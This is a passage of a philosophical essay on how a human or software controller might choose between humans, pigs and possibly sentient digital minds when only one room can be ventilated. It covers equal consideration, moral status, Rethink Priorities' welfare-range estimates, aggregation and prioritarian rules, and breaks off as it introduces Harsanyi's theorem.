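# Choosing between sentient beings: equal weight, aggregation and random selection in an AI's decisions

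## When the interests of sentient beings conflict

Many moral choices are about whom to help when the chooser cannot help everyone. A doctor may have one dose of a drug and two patients who will die without it. A rescue centre may have time to operate on only one of two injured animals. Moral philosophers have worked out several rules for such choices. Under some, the chooser adds up what is at stake on each side and helps the side with the larger total. Under others, the chooser puts one kind of being first, or draws lots.

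Much of the present literature responds to two writers of the 1970s. On the usual reading, John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that a rescuer who can save either five strangers or one has no duty to save the five merely because there are more of them. Peter Singer, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, argued that people who let the interests of their own species override the greater interests of another repeat the pattern of racism. Both wrote about choices made by humans. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should aim at, argues that as these systems spread across the world, they too will have to weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of other animals, and perhaps eventually against the interests of digital minds (software systems that might themselves matter morally).

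### Sentience, interests and claims

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) distinguish it from consciousness, which is having experiences of any sort. A creature that saw colours but never found anything pleasant or painful would be conscious without being sentient.

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas contrast moral patients with a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because of the person who needs it. They argue that sentience is enough to make a being a moral patient because suffering goes against the interests of any being that can feel it, and we owe it to such a being to reduce its suffering where we can. Some philosophers call this view orthodoxy. Others, including David Chalmers, hold that consciousness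 would be enough even without good or bad feelings.

Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being. An interest is a stake in one's welfare. According to *Moral Status*, if someone has an interest in something, events that promote or set back that interest make things go better or worse for that individual. A painting has no interests, since nothing that happens to it is good or bad for the painting. A sentient being has at least an interest in feeling good and not feeling bad. Philosophers disagree about how strong an interest most animals have in staying alive.

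A claim is more than an interest. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller sets out the account of the philosopher John Broome, for whom a claim is a reason to give someone a good that is also a duty to that person. In Piller's example, if I need an onion to cook dinner, I may have a claim on the neighbour I have helped in the past, but very few other people owe me an onion, however much I need it. On Broome's account, we ought to satisfy claims, which is a reason to satisfy as many as possible, and we ought to treat equal claims equally, which is what he means by fairness. A benefit to which nobody has a claim still adds to the total good, but withholding it is not unfair to anyone.

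Other writers define "claim" more broadly. Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* describes Alex Voorhoeve's definition, under which everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. The choice of definition matters most for animals. Read literally, Voorhoeve's wording gives a pig a claim whenever its welfare is at stake. Under Broome's definition, someone must first show that we owe the pig the good in question, and not everyone thinks we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a view on which the duty to distribute goods fairly need not extend to animals, so a farmer handing out feed need not worry about being fair to his cows and chickens. Someone who holds this view can still think it wrong to let the chickens starve.

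### What counts as a conflict case

A conflict case is a choice in which meeting one moral patient's interest means leaving another's unmet. The term comes from the literature on rescue. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, use it for choices between two groups of strangers when the rescuer can save either group but not both. They add that no one belongs to both groups, which excludes cases where the interests don't actually conflict. Suppose a boat can collect Jules alone, or Jules and Jim together. Jules is safe either way, so rescuing Jim doesn't conflict with his interests, and the rescuer should take them both.

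Many choices that look like conflicts turn out not to be. In Taurek's best-known example, as Lawlor describes it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, a man called David needs the whole supply of a drug to survive, while five other people need only a fifth of it each. Everyone could live if there were a second dose, or if David turned out to need less and the others less still. Any sensible chooser first looks for such a way out, and often finds one. The disputed rules are for cases where that search has failed.

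### Two rooms and power for one

One such case recurs throughout. A building has two sealed rooms, and after a power failure the backup supply can ventilate only one of them. A controller decides which, and cannot split the supply or switch it back and forth in time to help. Only the occupants of the ventilated room survive. Room A always holds one human, while the occupants of Room B change from one variant to the next.

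| Variant | Room A | Room B | Total moral weight, A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | one human | one human | 1 against 1 |
| (ii) | one human | five humans | 1 against 5 |
| (iii) | one human | three pigs, at 0.5 each | 1 against 1.5 |
| (iv) | one human | a computer running a possibly sentient digital mind | 1 against an unknown number |

Moral weight is the number by which a procedure multiplies a being's interest. The 0.5 for a pig is assumed rather than measured, and it could mean either that a pig has less to lose than a human or that its losses count for less.

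As in Bradley's *Saving People and Flipping Coins* (2009), all the occupants are strangers to the controller, none deserves to live more than another, and none is to blame for the danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the grounds of moral status, a parent has two reasons not to kill her own child, one that she shares with every other moral agent and one that comes from being the parent. If the human in Room A were the controller's daughter, a decision to ventilate Room A would therefore show very little about how humans compare with pigs. The case also excludes occupants such as a surgeon on the way to save ten other people, because their presence would obscure the comparison in the same way.

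Jeff Sebo uses a similar series of cases in *The Moral Circle* (2025; excerpted in Literary Hub). The staff of an animal rescue centre must choose between treating an elephant or an ant, then ten elephants or ten million ants, and finally between animals in a group that is half carbon-based and half silicon-based. Sebo points out that the last choice is harder than the others. Whatever we can say about how the welfare of elephants and ants compares rests on their similar kind of body and shared evolutionary past, which the silicon animals would lack.

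Variant (iv) needs a few more assumptions, because a computer that stops can usually start again. Butlin and Lappas list as open questions whether destroying a sentient AI system would be comparable to killing an animal, and what it would mean morally to switch the system off for a while, or to copy it and run both copies. To keep the four variants parallel, we assume that without ventilation the computer overheats and the only copy of the software is lost for good.

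The number of patients in Room B is also uncertain. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, observes that one model on one cluster of processors might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that makes one individual or a hundred. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the related problem of how to combine the interests of thousands of nearly identical copies. Variant (iv) assumes that Room B contains at most one mind.

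Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think that any AI system existing when they wrote was conscious, and Shiller calls digital minds largely hypothetical for now. The experts whom Butlin and Lappas survey disagree widely about future systems. In 2023 Chalmers suggested a probability of 25 per cent or more that conscious successors to today's language models would exist within a decade, but warned against taking the figure too seriously. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness requires life, in which case no program on an ordinary computer would be conscious. Outward behaviour may not settle the question. Shiller's estimates count systems by traits that an observer can check, such as stable goals and flexible intelligence, and he deliberately leaves open whether these systems have any experience, so a system could score highly on his list and still have no welfare.

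### Four ways to choose

Under equal weighting, the controller assesses how strong each occupant's interest in surviving is and counts equally strong interests equally, whatever the being's species or material. Under aggregation, the controller adds up the weighted interests in each room and ventilates the room with the larger total, which is Room B in variants (ii) and (iii). Under ranking by status, the controller ventilates the room holding the being whose interests count for more than equally strong interests of the others. Under random selection, the controller draws lots, either with the same chance for both rooms or with chances based on the numbers and weights.

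Some of these rules can be combined. Equal weighting determines how much each interest counts but not what to do when there are five of them, so someone who accepts it can either add the interests up or toss a coin. Taurek and most of his critics agree that the six humans in variant (ii) matter equally, but they disagree about what follows from that. If all humans have the same status, ranking by status can't settle that variant without another rule.

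### What makes a choice right, and how to make it

A philosopher who defends one of these rules may be offering a standard of rightness, which is an account of what makes one choice right and another wrong, or a decision procedure, which is a method for a controller to follow when the power fails. John Rawls was looking for a decision procedure when he asked, at the start of *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, whether there is a reasonable procedure strong enough, at least in some cases, to settle which of two competing interests should prevail.

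The distinction became standard in discussions of act utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right when no alternative would produce more welfare overall. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who rejected the theory because it is so hard to apply had confused an account of what makes acts right with a method for choosing them. Askell, in *Act utilitarianism*, likewise treats the instruction to maximise total well-being as a criterion of rightness, not as advice on how to deliberate. The encyclopedia entry *Consequentialism* (2020) adds that people can accept such a theory without spending all their time calculating. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that people who judge acts by their consequences should recommend a procedure made up mostly of rules. He also warns of trouble for those who recommend rules in practice but give them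 no part in what makes an act right.

Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, imagines that he has a free afternoon and enough money for either a film or a lottery ticket. Ten thousand tickets remain unsold, and buyers may choose any number. Number 4711 will win a million dollars, which he could give to Oxfam, but he has no way of knowing that it will win. If rightness depends only on what would in fact turn out best, he ought to buy that ticket, and it is wrong of him to see the film. Bergström concludes that this standard must be mistaken, because moral norms exist to guide action and this one cannot. Many consequentialists avoid the problem by judging an act by what the agent could foresee.

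The controller in variant (iv) is in much the same position. If the software in Room B feels nothing, then judged only by actual results, ventilating Room B would be a terrible mistake, because a human would die so that a machine could be cooled. But the controller cannot check whether the software feels anything. A usable procedure has to rely on what is available in the control room, perhaps a rough probability or a default that someone chose in advance.

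A lottery can be just a way to settle a choice, or it can be part of what makes the choice good. For someone who cares only about totals, the two sums in variant (i) are equal, so a coin is a convenient way to stop dithering, and always ventilating the room on the left would do no worse. On Broome's view, as Piller explains it, giving both people the same chance treats their equal claims equally to some extent, so the draw is fairer than simply giving the air to one of them. Arguments for random selection often switch between these two roles, and an objection to one may not apply to the other.

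### When the controller is a machine

So far the controller could be a person at a panel. If it is software, somebody has to choose the rule before the power fails, and every building that runs the software then applies the same rule, with any bias it contains. If the system learns its behaviour from training data, nobody may ever write the rule down, but the disposition to favour one room is still there before the power fails.

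Lang and Lawlor stress that Taurek never says a rescuer must toss a coin. He says that he would toss one, which leaves other rescuers free to do something else. That answer is enough for a person, who will do one thing or another when the moment comes. But an engineer has to program the controller to ventilate the larger group, toss a coin, or follow some third rule, and knowing that several of these are acceptable doesn't tell her which to choose.

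A rule chosen in advance can also be justified by what everyone has reason to want before they know their positions, whereas a rescuer on the spot can appeal only to what they would have wanted. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Taurek, describes a captain who steers for the end of an island where more people are waiting and argues that everyone would have wanted this if asked before they knew where they would be standing. In variant (ii), if six people are each equally likely to be the one in Room A, a rule of saving the larger group gives each of them a five in six chance of surviving, while a fair coin gives each of them one in two, so all six have good reason to vote for saving the larger group.

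The argument depends on the phrase "equally likely". Someone whose job always puts her alone in Room A would be voting for her own death in any power failure. In variant (iii), the human could never have been one of the pigs, and the pigs can't be asked how they would vote.

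## Equal weight, welfare capacity and moral status

### Four kinds of equality

The pigs in Room B have no vote, so whoever writes the controller's rule has to decide how much they count. People mean at least four different things when they say that the pigs should count equally with the human. The controller would act differently depending on which meaning was used, so the rule's writer has to specify which one.

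The best-known meaning of equal weight is the equal consideration of interests, a principle Peter Singer argued for in *Animal Liberation*. Jeff Sebo explains in Literary Hub's excerpt from *The Moral Circle* that, under this principle, two equally strong interests have the same value, even if one belongs to an elephant and the other to an ant. Equal weight per being is a stronger demand, that each being's life count as much as any other's. Equal chances gives each being the same probability of getting help, and equal shares gives each the same amount of whatever is being distributed.

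Suppose a vet has one bottle of painkiller and two patients, an elephant with a broken leg and a mouse with a sore paw. Equal shares would mean giving each animal half the bottle, which would do little for the elephant and kill the mouse. Equal chances would mean tossing a coin to decide which animal to treat. Under Singer's principle, the vet would treat whichever animal is in worse pain, presumably the elephant. Equal weight per being applies only when lives are at stake. If the vet could save only one of the two, the mouse's life would count for as much as the elephant's.

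Singer's principle allows very unequal treatment because interests differ in size. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* quotes him arguing that a human dying of cancer probably suffers more than a mouse would, since the human remembers more, understands more and can see what is coming. He also thinks it isn't prejudiced to value the life of a self-aware being that plans for the future above the life of a being that lacks these abilities. A follower of Singer could therefore ventilate Room A in variant (iii) if she thought the human had more to lose than the three pigs together, but she may not give a pig's pain less weight just because it is a pig's. The principle also gives priority to a pig in agony over a person with a mild headache.

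### The elephant and the ant

Sebo's rescue centre example shows how Singer's principle differs from equal weight per being. The staff can choose between the elephant and the ant only by considering which has more to lose. They may all agree that equal interests count equally and still disagree about which to choose, because they disagree about whether the two animals' interests are equal.

On what Sebo calls the equal-weight view, an elephant and an ant have equally much at stake. Each species has its own form of life, and we can judge a life only by the standards of its own species. The best elephant life is better for an elephant and the best ant life is better for an ant, but neither is better in general. On the unequal-weight view, the elephant has more at stake. Its brain is more complex, so it can feel more happiness and suffering at any moment, and it lives longer, so it can feel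 more of them in total.

It is hard to say how much more. Sebo warns against inferring it from neuron counts, because ten times as many neurons might mean five or twenty times as much welfare. Lifespan is also an imperfect guide, since some brains run faster than others and may fit more experience into the same minute. He stays neutral between the two views and assumes only that Singer's principle is very likely correct.

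The argument for the equal-weight view has a gap, though. If we can judge each life only by the standards of its own kind, it follows that the elephant's life isn't better than the ant's, but the two might be incomparable rather than equal. This matters when the numbers change. A second ant should tip the balance if an elephant and an ant have exactly equal stakes, but it may well change nothing if their stakes are incomparable, and then the staff need some other way to choose. To get equality, a defender has to add that a being at the top of its own range has the same amount of welfare whatever kind of being it is. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from each species having its own standards.

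### More welfare, or welfare that counts for more

Someone who thinks a human counts for more than a pig could mean either of two things. The human may have a greater capacity for welfare, meaning that her life can go better or worse than a pig's. Or she may have a higher moral status, in which case the same amount of welfare matters more when it is hers.

Welfare capacity and moral status are hard to tell apart when lives are at stake, but easier to distinguish with small discomforts. Suppose the ventilation falters for an hour, and the stuffy air makes a human and a pig equally uncomfortable. If the human counts for more only because her life can contain greater highs and lows, the two hours matter equally. If she has a higher moral status, her hour matters more.

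The word "can" also needs a precise meaning. A god could give a pig the reasoning powers of a superintelligent machine, and then perhaps her life could go very well. If we assume she will spend her life in a narrow crate on a factory farm, it can only go badly. Neither answer helps much in deciding how to treat pigs, so *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* limits capacity to the normal variation among typical members of a species.

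Whether humans have a greater capacity for welfare than other animals depends partly on what welfare is. Some philosophers think it includes goods such as friendship and wisdom. Octopuses are solitary and frogs don't contemplate theories, so on this view their lives can't go as well as ours. Others think welfare consists of getting what you want. Humans have complicated desires, but a honey bee might strongly desire to visit each particular flower in a meadow, and a praying mantis's desire to mate might be stronger than any desire a human has had.

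If welfare is only pleasure and pain, there is evidence both for and against the view that greater mental powers bring a greater capacity for welfare. They make new kinds of suffering possible, such as the emotional torment a torturer can add to physical pain. But they can also ease suffering. A patient having a painful procedure knows what it is for and that it will soon be over, while a dog at the vet knows neither. Evolution may also have given simpler animals stronger pains, because a poor learner needs a stronger signal. *Comparisons of Capacity* replies that these points concern how much animals do suffer, when the question is how much they could. This reply works for the dog but is less convincing for the poor learner. If an animal needs stronger pain to learn at all, the worst pain it can feel may be worse than ours, which would give it a greater capacity for suffering.

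### Whether moral status comes in degrees

Philosophers call the view that moral status doesn't vary "unitarian" and the view that it does "hierarchical". Singer is a unitarian. Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchical view in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). His main argument is that the features that make a being matter morally come in degrees, so we should expect a being with more of them to count for more, unless there is a special explanation why not. He takes these features to be the capacities for welfare and for rational choice.

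A unitarian can accept that the features behind moral status come in degrees and still deny that status does. Many countries let people vote at eighteen and give them no extra votes as they get older. Kagan could answer that we know why voting works like that, and that the unitarian needs a similar explanation for moral status. Singer has one, at least for pain. He holds that only intensity and duration make one pain worse than another, so two pains that match in both are equally bad, however intelligent the sufferers are.

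Another of Kagan's arguments concerns well-off mice. Suppose a mouse's welfare can never rise above 10, while a human's can reach 100. A mouse at 9 is doing about as well as a mouse can, and a human at 10 is miserable, but the mouse is still worse off. Anyone who thinks that we should help the worse off first, or that inequality is bad in itself, seems committed to helping the mouse. Kagan finds this impossible to take seriously, and he avoids it by adjusting welfare levels for status before comparing them. Tatjana Višak responds to such cases by rejecting any theory of welfare that puts mice so far below humans to begin with, which brings her close to Sebo's equal-weight view.

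The happy mouse is a problem only for people who believe that moral status doesn't vary, that mice have far less welfare than we do, and that the worse off have priority. A unitarian who cares only about total welfare considers how much good the help would do, and the mouse can gain only one more point.

If a hierarchical view holds that status rises smoothly with intelligence, it implies that adults count for more than babies, and astrophysicists for more than social media influencers. Few people accept either conclusion. Kagan suggests that status comes in a small number of levels, perhaps six, and that for practical purposes we should normally assign an animal to a level by its species. Astrophysicists and influencers would then have the same status, but someone would still have to decide where the levels begin, how far apart they are, and how to weigh the relevant capacities against each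 other. Jean Kazez, who is sympathetic to hierarchy, admits that she can't rank bower birds, crows and wolves, because the bower bird is the best artist, the crow is the cleverest and the wolf is the most sociable.

Unitarians and hierarchists often agree about what to do. Elizabeth Harman, a unitarian, argues that a sudden, painless death harms a person more than it harms a cat, because it defeats the person's plans and leaves no chance to say goodbye. A hierarchist would say that much the same mental capacities give the person a higher status. Either could ventilate Room A when Room B holds a single cat. They disagree about the stuffy hour, where the human and the animal suffer equally.

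### Estimating welfare ranges

The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species as fractions of the human range. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can be in at a given moment. The researchers assumed that moral status doesn't vary and that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, a view called hedonism.

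Nobody can directly measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for, such as learning from mistakes or comparing options. They listed about a hundred traits that might go with more intense feelings if those theories are right, and searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species. One trait was reversal learning, the ability to stop making a response that used to earn a reward. They fed the results into several models and ran simulations to get a spread of possible ranges for each species.

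The researchers then made two adjustments. First, they allowed for the possibility that experience runs faster in some animals than in others. They thought it about 70 per cent likely that it does so in a way that matters morally, and about 40 per cent likely that its speed can be roughly measured by how fast a light has to flicker before the animal sees it as steady. Second, they scaled each estimate down to allow for the possibility that the species isn't sentient. The results, with humans at 1, were as follows.

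| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
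| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The intervals matter more than the medians. At the median, three pigs count for about one and a half humans. At the 5th percentile they count for 0.015 of a human, and at the 95th for slightly over three. A controller that used only the medians would treat the estimate for pigs as far more certain than it is.

Rethink Priorities calls the figures placeholders, and its researchers agree with critics that it is implausible for bees to have a larger welfare range than salmon. They left the result alone because they had no principled way to correct it and suspected themselves of favouring animals with backbones. They also recorded each trait as present or absent, although many traits come in degrees. Parental care, for example, clearly differs between humans and chickens, but they saw no way to score the difference without building in a bias towards humans.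 Their literature search turned up few negative results, which may make the estimates too high, but they also counted missing evidence against the animals, which pushes the estimates down.

The animals' figures depend heavily on hedonism. The researchers think that rejecting it might cut those figures by about two thirds, but not by much more. A pig's figure would then be about 0.17, and three pigs would total about half a human. A reader who accepts every finding about pig behaviour, but thinks there is more to a good life than feeling good, could therefore reverse the controller's choice in variant (iii).

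In 2024 the project's leader, Bob Fischer, edited *Weighing animal welfare*, a book that reports the project's results in full. It is a better source than the online table for figures to use in a real decision.

### Comparing carbon with silicon

This method is hard to apply to the digital mind in variant (iv), which, like Sebo's silicon animals, shares no ancestry with us. If a trait goes with strong feelings in humans, we have some reason to expect the same in chickens, but a computer program might have the trait for quite different reasons. Reversal learning is easy to program, and nobody thinks that a few lines of code suffer when the reward moves. Similarly, even if animals with more processing power have more intense experiences, a given amount of it on a silicon chip might go with much stronger feelings, much weaker ones or none.

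Software also has no normal variation to use as a standard. We set aside the pig with godlike reasoning because no actual pig is like that. But an engineer might be able to widen a program's range of feeling in an afternoon, and it is unclear whether that would count as an unnatural alteration or as the program's next version.

The comparison may still be possible. A doctor treats a patient with a severed artery before one with a paper cut without agonising over it, even though people have doubted that we can compare two humans' welfare, since neither can feel what the other feels. Researchers are now developing methods for comparing welfare across species, which also once seemed hopeless. This is mildly encouraging, though both earlier steps relied on shared biology, which is missing here.

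Many decisions need only a rough comparison. If one being is probably in agony and another is mildly annoyed, the controller doesn't need a precise measure of their welfare. A digital mind might also be able to tell us how it feels, which no ant can do. Today's language models learned to talk about feelings from human writing, so their reports are weak evidence, but researchers may come to understand later systems well enough to give their reports some weight. Comparing welfare would be easier if it turned out to depend on satisfied desires, because a being's behaviour shows something of what it wants.

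In the worst case, silicon feelings would be so different in kind from ours that no common scale exists. More research wouldn't help, because there would be no fact about how the two compare. The controller would need a rule that works without a comparison.

### A formula for moral weight

These ideas combine into a simple formula:

moral weight = probability of sentience × welfare range × moral status

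A typical human scores 1 on each factor. For a pig, *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives an average probability of sentience of 0.925. Suppose a sentient pig's welfare range is 0.55 of a human's. A unitarian gives the pig a moral status of 1, the same as a human's, and gets 0.925 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.51.

Suppose that the power will return before anyone dies, but that everyone in the room without air will first have an hour as bad as any they can experience. If the weights can be added, three pigs at about 0.51 each come to about 1.53 against the human's 1, so the controller ventilates Room B. A hierarchist who accepts all the same facts about pigs but sets a pig's moral status at 0.6 gets about 0.31 per pig and 0.92 for the three, so the controller ventilates Room A.

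When lives are at stake, the comparison also has to include years of life, because these ranges describe welfare at a single moment. Suppose the human has forty years left, each pig has ten, and all of them can expect to do equally well by the standards of their own kind. Three pigs then stand to lose 3 × 0.51 × 10, or about 15 years at the human scale, against the human's 40. So the 0.5 per pig in variant (iii) has to be a lifetime figure, with the years already counted, and not Rethink Priorities' 0.515. Rethink Priorities makes a similar point when it denies that its table implies one person is worth about three chickens. An animal with half our range and a ten-year lifespan has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives to eighty.

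The first factor in the formula also assumes that the probability that a being matters at all is the probability that it is sentient. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes an argument against this. The argument starts from the premise that anything that can be benefited or harmed deserves some moral concern. On a popular theory of welfare, satisfying a being's desires benefits it, and it is an open question whether a being could have desires without any conscious experience. Mogensen doesn't quite accept the argument in this simple form, but he thinks a version of it is plausible. If he is right, a digital mind could feel nothing and still have a moral weight above zero.

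### How double counting happens

The easiest mistake is to multiply the figures in Rethink Priorities' table by a probability of sentience, which they already include. This matters little for pigs, whose probability of sentience is 0.925, so their figure only falls from 0.515 to about 0.48. It matters much more for bees, whose average probability of sentience is 0.466, so their figure falls from 0.071 to 0.033. Suppose the choice is between sparing one human or twenty bees a minute of the worst pain they can feel. At the table's median, the bees' total is 1.42 against the human's 1, which favors sparing the bees, but the mistake lowers their total to 0.66 and reverses the choice.

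Welfare range is easy to count twice too. The range is meant to convert a change measured on an animal's own scale into human terms. Rethink Priorities illustrates the conversion with a hen who moves from a cage to a cage-free barn. Suppose that a chicken's range is a tenth of ours, and that the move takes her from half as badly off as a chicken can be to a quarter as badly off. She gains a quarter of the bad half of her range, and multiplying that by a tenth gives 2.5 per cent. Forty hens would therefore gain as much in a year as one human gains from an extra year in full health. But if someone has already judged the hen's relief to be slight compared with a human's, that judgement includes the conversion, and multiplying by a tenth again would give her relief a tenth of the weight it should have.

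A third kind of double counting may not be a mistake. Kagan holds that moral standing rests partly on the capacity for welfare. If a pig has half our welfare range, and we therefore also set its status at half, its weight falls to a quarter. *Comparisons of Capacity* objects that a life that is more valuable because it contains more good things shouldn't get extra weight for being more valuable. It suggests that the same mental abilities might affect both range and status without either depending on the other. A pig would still lose out twice for lacking one ability. A hierarchist can reply that the ability affects both how much welfare a being can have and how much that welfare counts. She then needs to argue for each effect separately, because showing that an ability increases a being's capacity for welfare doesn't show that it makes that welfare count more.

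### Two ants against a stranger

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, test Sebo's ideas with a runaway trolley case. A human stranger stands on one track and two ants on the other. Suppose that ants are moral patients, that all moral patients have an equal stake in life, that equal interests count equally, and that we can add lives together. Then it seems we must steer the trolley at the stranger. On the same assumptions, taking antibiotics looks monstrous if microbes are moral patients too.

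The argument needs all four assumptions. An earlier version of the essay, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), draws the conclusion from equal weight and equal consideration alone, but if ants count, those two assumptions give only a tie between one ant and one stranger. Two ants outweigh the stranger only if lives add up, which some philosophers deny. Sebo doesn't assert all four assumptions but treats each as having a real chance of being correct. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that this doesn't make the combination a live possibility. If the four were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all were correct would be about 6 per cent.

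Most people will take the case as a reason to reject equal weight per being. On the unequal-weight view, two ants do not outweigh the stranger. Rethink Priorities published no figure for ants, but at its median for bees, two ants would count for 0.14 of a human, even before we consider the years each would lose.

Large numbers of beings can still outweigh the stranger even if each has a low weight. In an aside about how many representatives each species might have on a citizens' panel, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that insects have a 10 per cent chance of having one-millionth of our sentience. Since there are about ten billion billion insects, multiplying the three numbers gives them roughly a hundred representatives for each human one.

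### Minds above ours

Ranking beings by moral status can block the conclusion that enough ants outweigh the stranger. If humans are above a status threshold that no insect reaches, and beings above it always take priority, then the stranger comes before any number of ants. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this "suspiciously self-serving". The threshold gives humans priority over every other animal on Earth, but those who propose it rarely add a higher one that some engineered mind might one day reach and humans would not.

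One argument poses a dilemma about whether humans stand above the other animals. If our rationality, sociability, emotional depth and taste in art put us above them, then a future being with more of all these should stand above us for the same reason. If we don't stand above the other animals, their combined interests may outweigh ours.

The choice of scale partly hides this problem. *Comparisons of Capacity* measures status from 0 to a maximum of 1, so anyone who gives humans a 1 rules out higher beings without an argument. Unitarians face the problem too, because welfare range has no such ceiling. Rethink Priorities' 95th-percentile figures for welfare range put pigs, shrimp and octopuses above humans. If the digital mind in Room B had ten times our welfare range and the same status, it would outweigh nine people in Room A.

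Under the equal-weight view, those nine people would be saved, since one enormous mind would count for no more than one of them. But under the same view, the two ants would be saved instead of the stranger. Of the positions considered here, only drawing the line just below humans protects people in both cases, which may explain why that position is so popular.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong draw different conclusions. One is tempted to think that humanity doesn't deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather revise any principle that takes that priority away. Anyone who wants to keep the line between humans and other beings has to explain why it falls there without mentioning who is on which side. The capacity for rational choice might justify the line, if what matters is being able to weigh reasons at all and weighing them faster adds nothing. But then any AI system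 with that capacity would have the same priority as us, and it isn't obvious that a newborn baby would.

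## Adding up welfare and its limits

### The sum rule

A chooser who draws no line around humans can put every being's interests into one total. Under the sum rule, the chooser estimates how each option would change each being's welfare, multiplies that change by the being's moral weight, adds up the products and takes the option with the largest total:

total for an option = sum over all beings of (moral weight × change in welfare)

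The change is a fraction of what each being has to gain or lose, so surviving counts as 1 for both a pig and a human. In variant (iii), sending air to Room A gives a total of 1 × 1 = 1, and sending it to Room B gives 3 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the controller saves the pigs and the human dies.

Small changes to the numbers can change the answer. At a weight of one third per pig, the two rooms tie. If the pigs could survive without ventilation, but with lung damage that reduced their future welfare by 60 per cent, the benefit of sending air to Room B would be only 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and the controller would save the human.

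People who can't accept the human's death in variant (iii) can reject either the weights or the adding. The weights look weaker, since 0.5 for a pig is a guess, while philosophers have argued for two centuries about utilitarianism, the best-known theory that adds up welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* calls this reasoning circular. Part of the evidence for utilitarianism is that it fits common judgements about right and wrong. If it fits them only when animals have much smaller welfare ranges than humans, nobody can use that fit as a reason to reject larger ranges.

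### The worse off and the strongest claim

Prioritarians also add up welfare, but they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One simple version adds up the square roots of lifetime welfare, so going from 0 to 1 counts for more than going from 1 to 2. Suppose nobody in either room has had any welfare so far, a human who survives will reach 1, and a pig who survives will reach 0.5. Each surviving pig then adds about 0.71, and three add about 2.12.

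Another rule is to satisfy the strongest single claim, no matter how many weaker claims compete with it. Here "claim" has Voorhoeve's broad sense, in which anyone whose welfare is at stake has one. If the strength of a claim depends only on how much the being would gain, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | (i) one human against one | (ii) one human against five | (iii) one human against three pigs |
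|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | tie | Room B, 5 to 1 | Room B, 1.5 to 1 |
| Extra weight for the worse off | tie | Room B, 5 to 1 | Room B, 2.12 to 1 |
| Strongest single claim | tie | tie | Room A, 1 to 0.5 |

The last rule stops the pigs from outweighing the human, but it also gives the controller no reason to save five humans rather than one, which is close to what Taurek believed. Letting numbers break ties helps only a little, because exact ties are easily lost. If the woman in Room A could expect to live a week longer than any of the five people in Room B, she would have the strongest claim and all five would die.

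Priority to the worse off has a different problem, because it strengthens the pigs' case even though nothing bad has happened to them. They are worse off only because, on these figures, a pig's life can't contain as much welfare as a human's. Kagan's contented mouse raises the same difficulty. Peter Vallentyne pointed out in "Of Mice and Men" (2005) that someone who wants to reduce inequality in welfare and gives mice the same status as humans has to move resources from humans to mice on a huge scale. He called this the Problematic Conclusion.

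The severity of the problem depends on how much priority the worse off get. Kagan's mouse is at 9 out of a possible 10, and his miserable human is at 10 out of a possible 100. Under the square-root rule, one extra point is worth 0.16 for the mouse and 0.15 for the human, so helping the mouse is very slightly better. But if the same effort would lift the human to 100, her gain would be worth 6.84, slightly more than a gain of one point each for forty-two mice. If the chooser must always help whoever is worst off, the human gets nothing until every mouse has reached 10.

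One fix is to compare how well each being is doing with how well it could do. The mouse is then at 90 per cent of its maximum and the human at 10 per cent, so the human takes priority. But a shrimp at 5 per cent of its own tiny maximum would take priority over the human, and under a strict rule we would have to raise the shrimp to 6 per cent before helping the human at all.

### Harsanyi's theorem

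The economist John Harsanyi published the main formal argument for adding up welfare in 1955. It rests on three assumptions. First, each individual ranks risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Second, the chooser's overall ranking works the same way. Third, if two prospects are equally good for every individual, they are equally good overall. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but for pigs we can instead rank prospects by how good they are for each pig.

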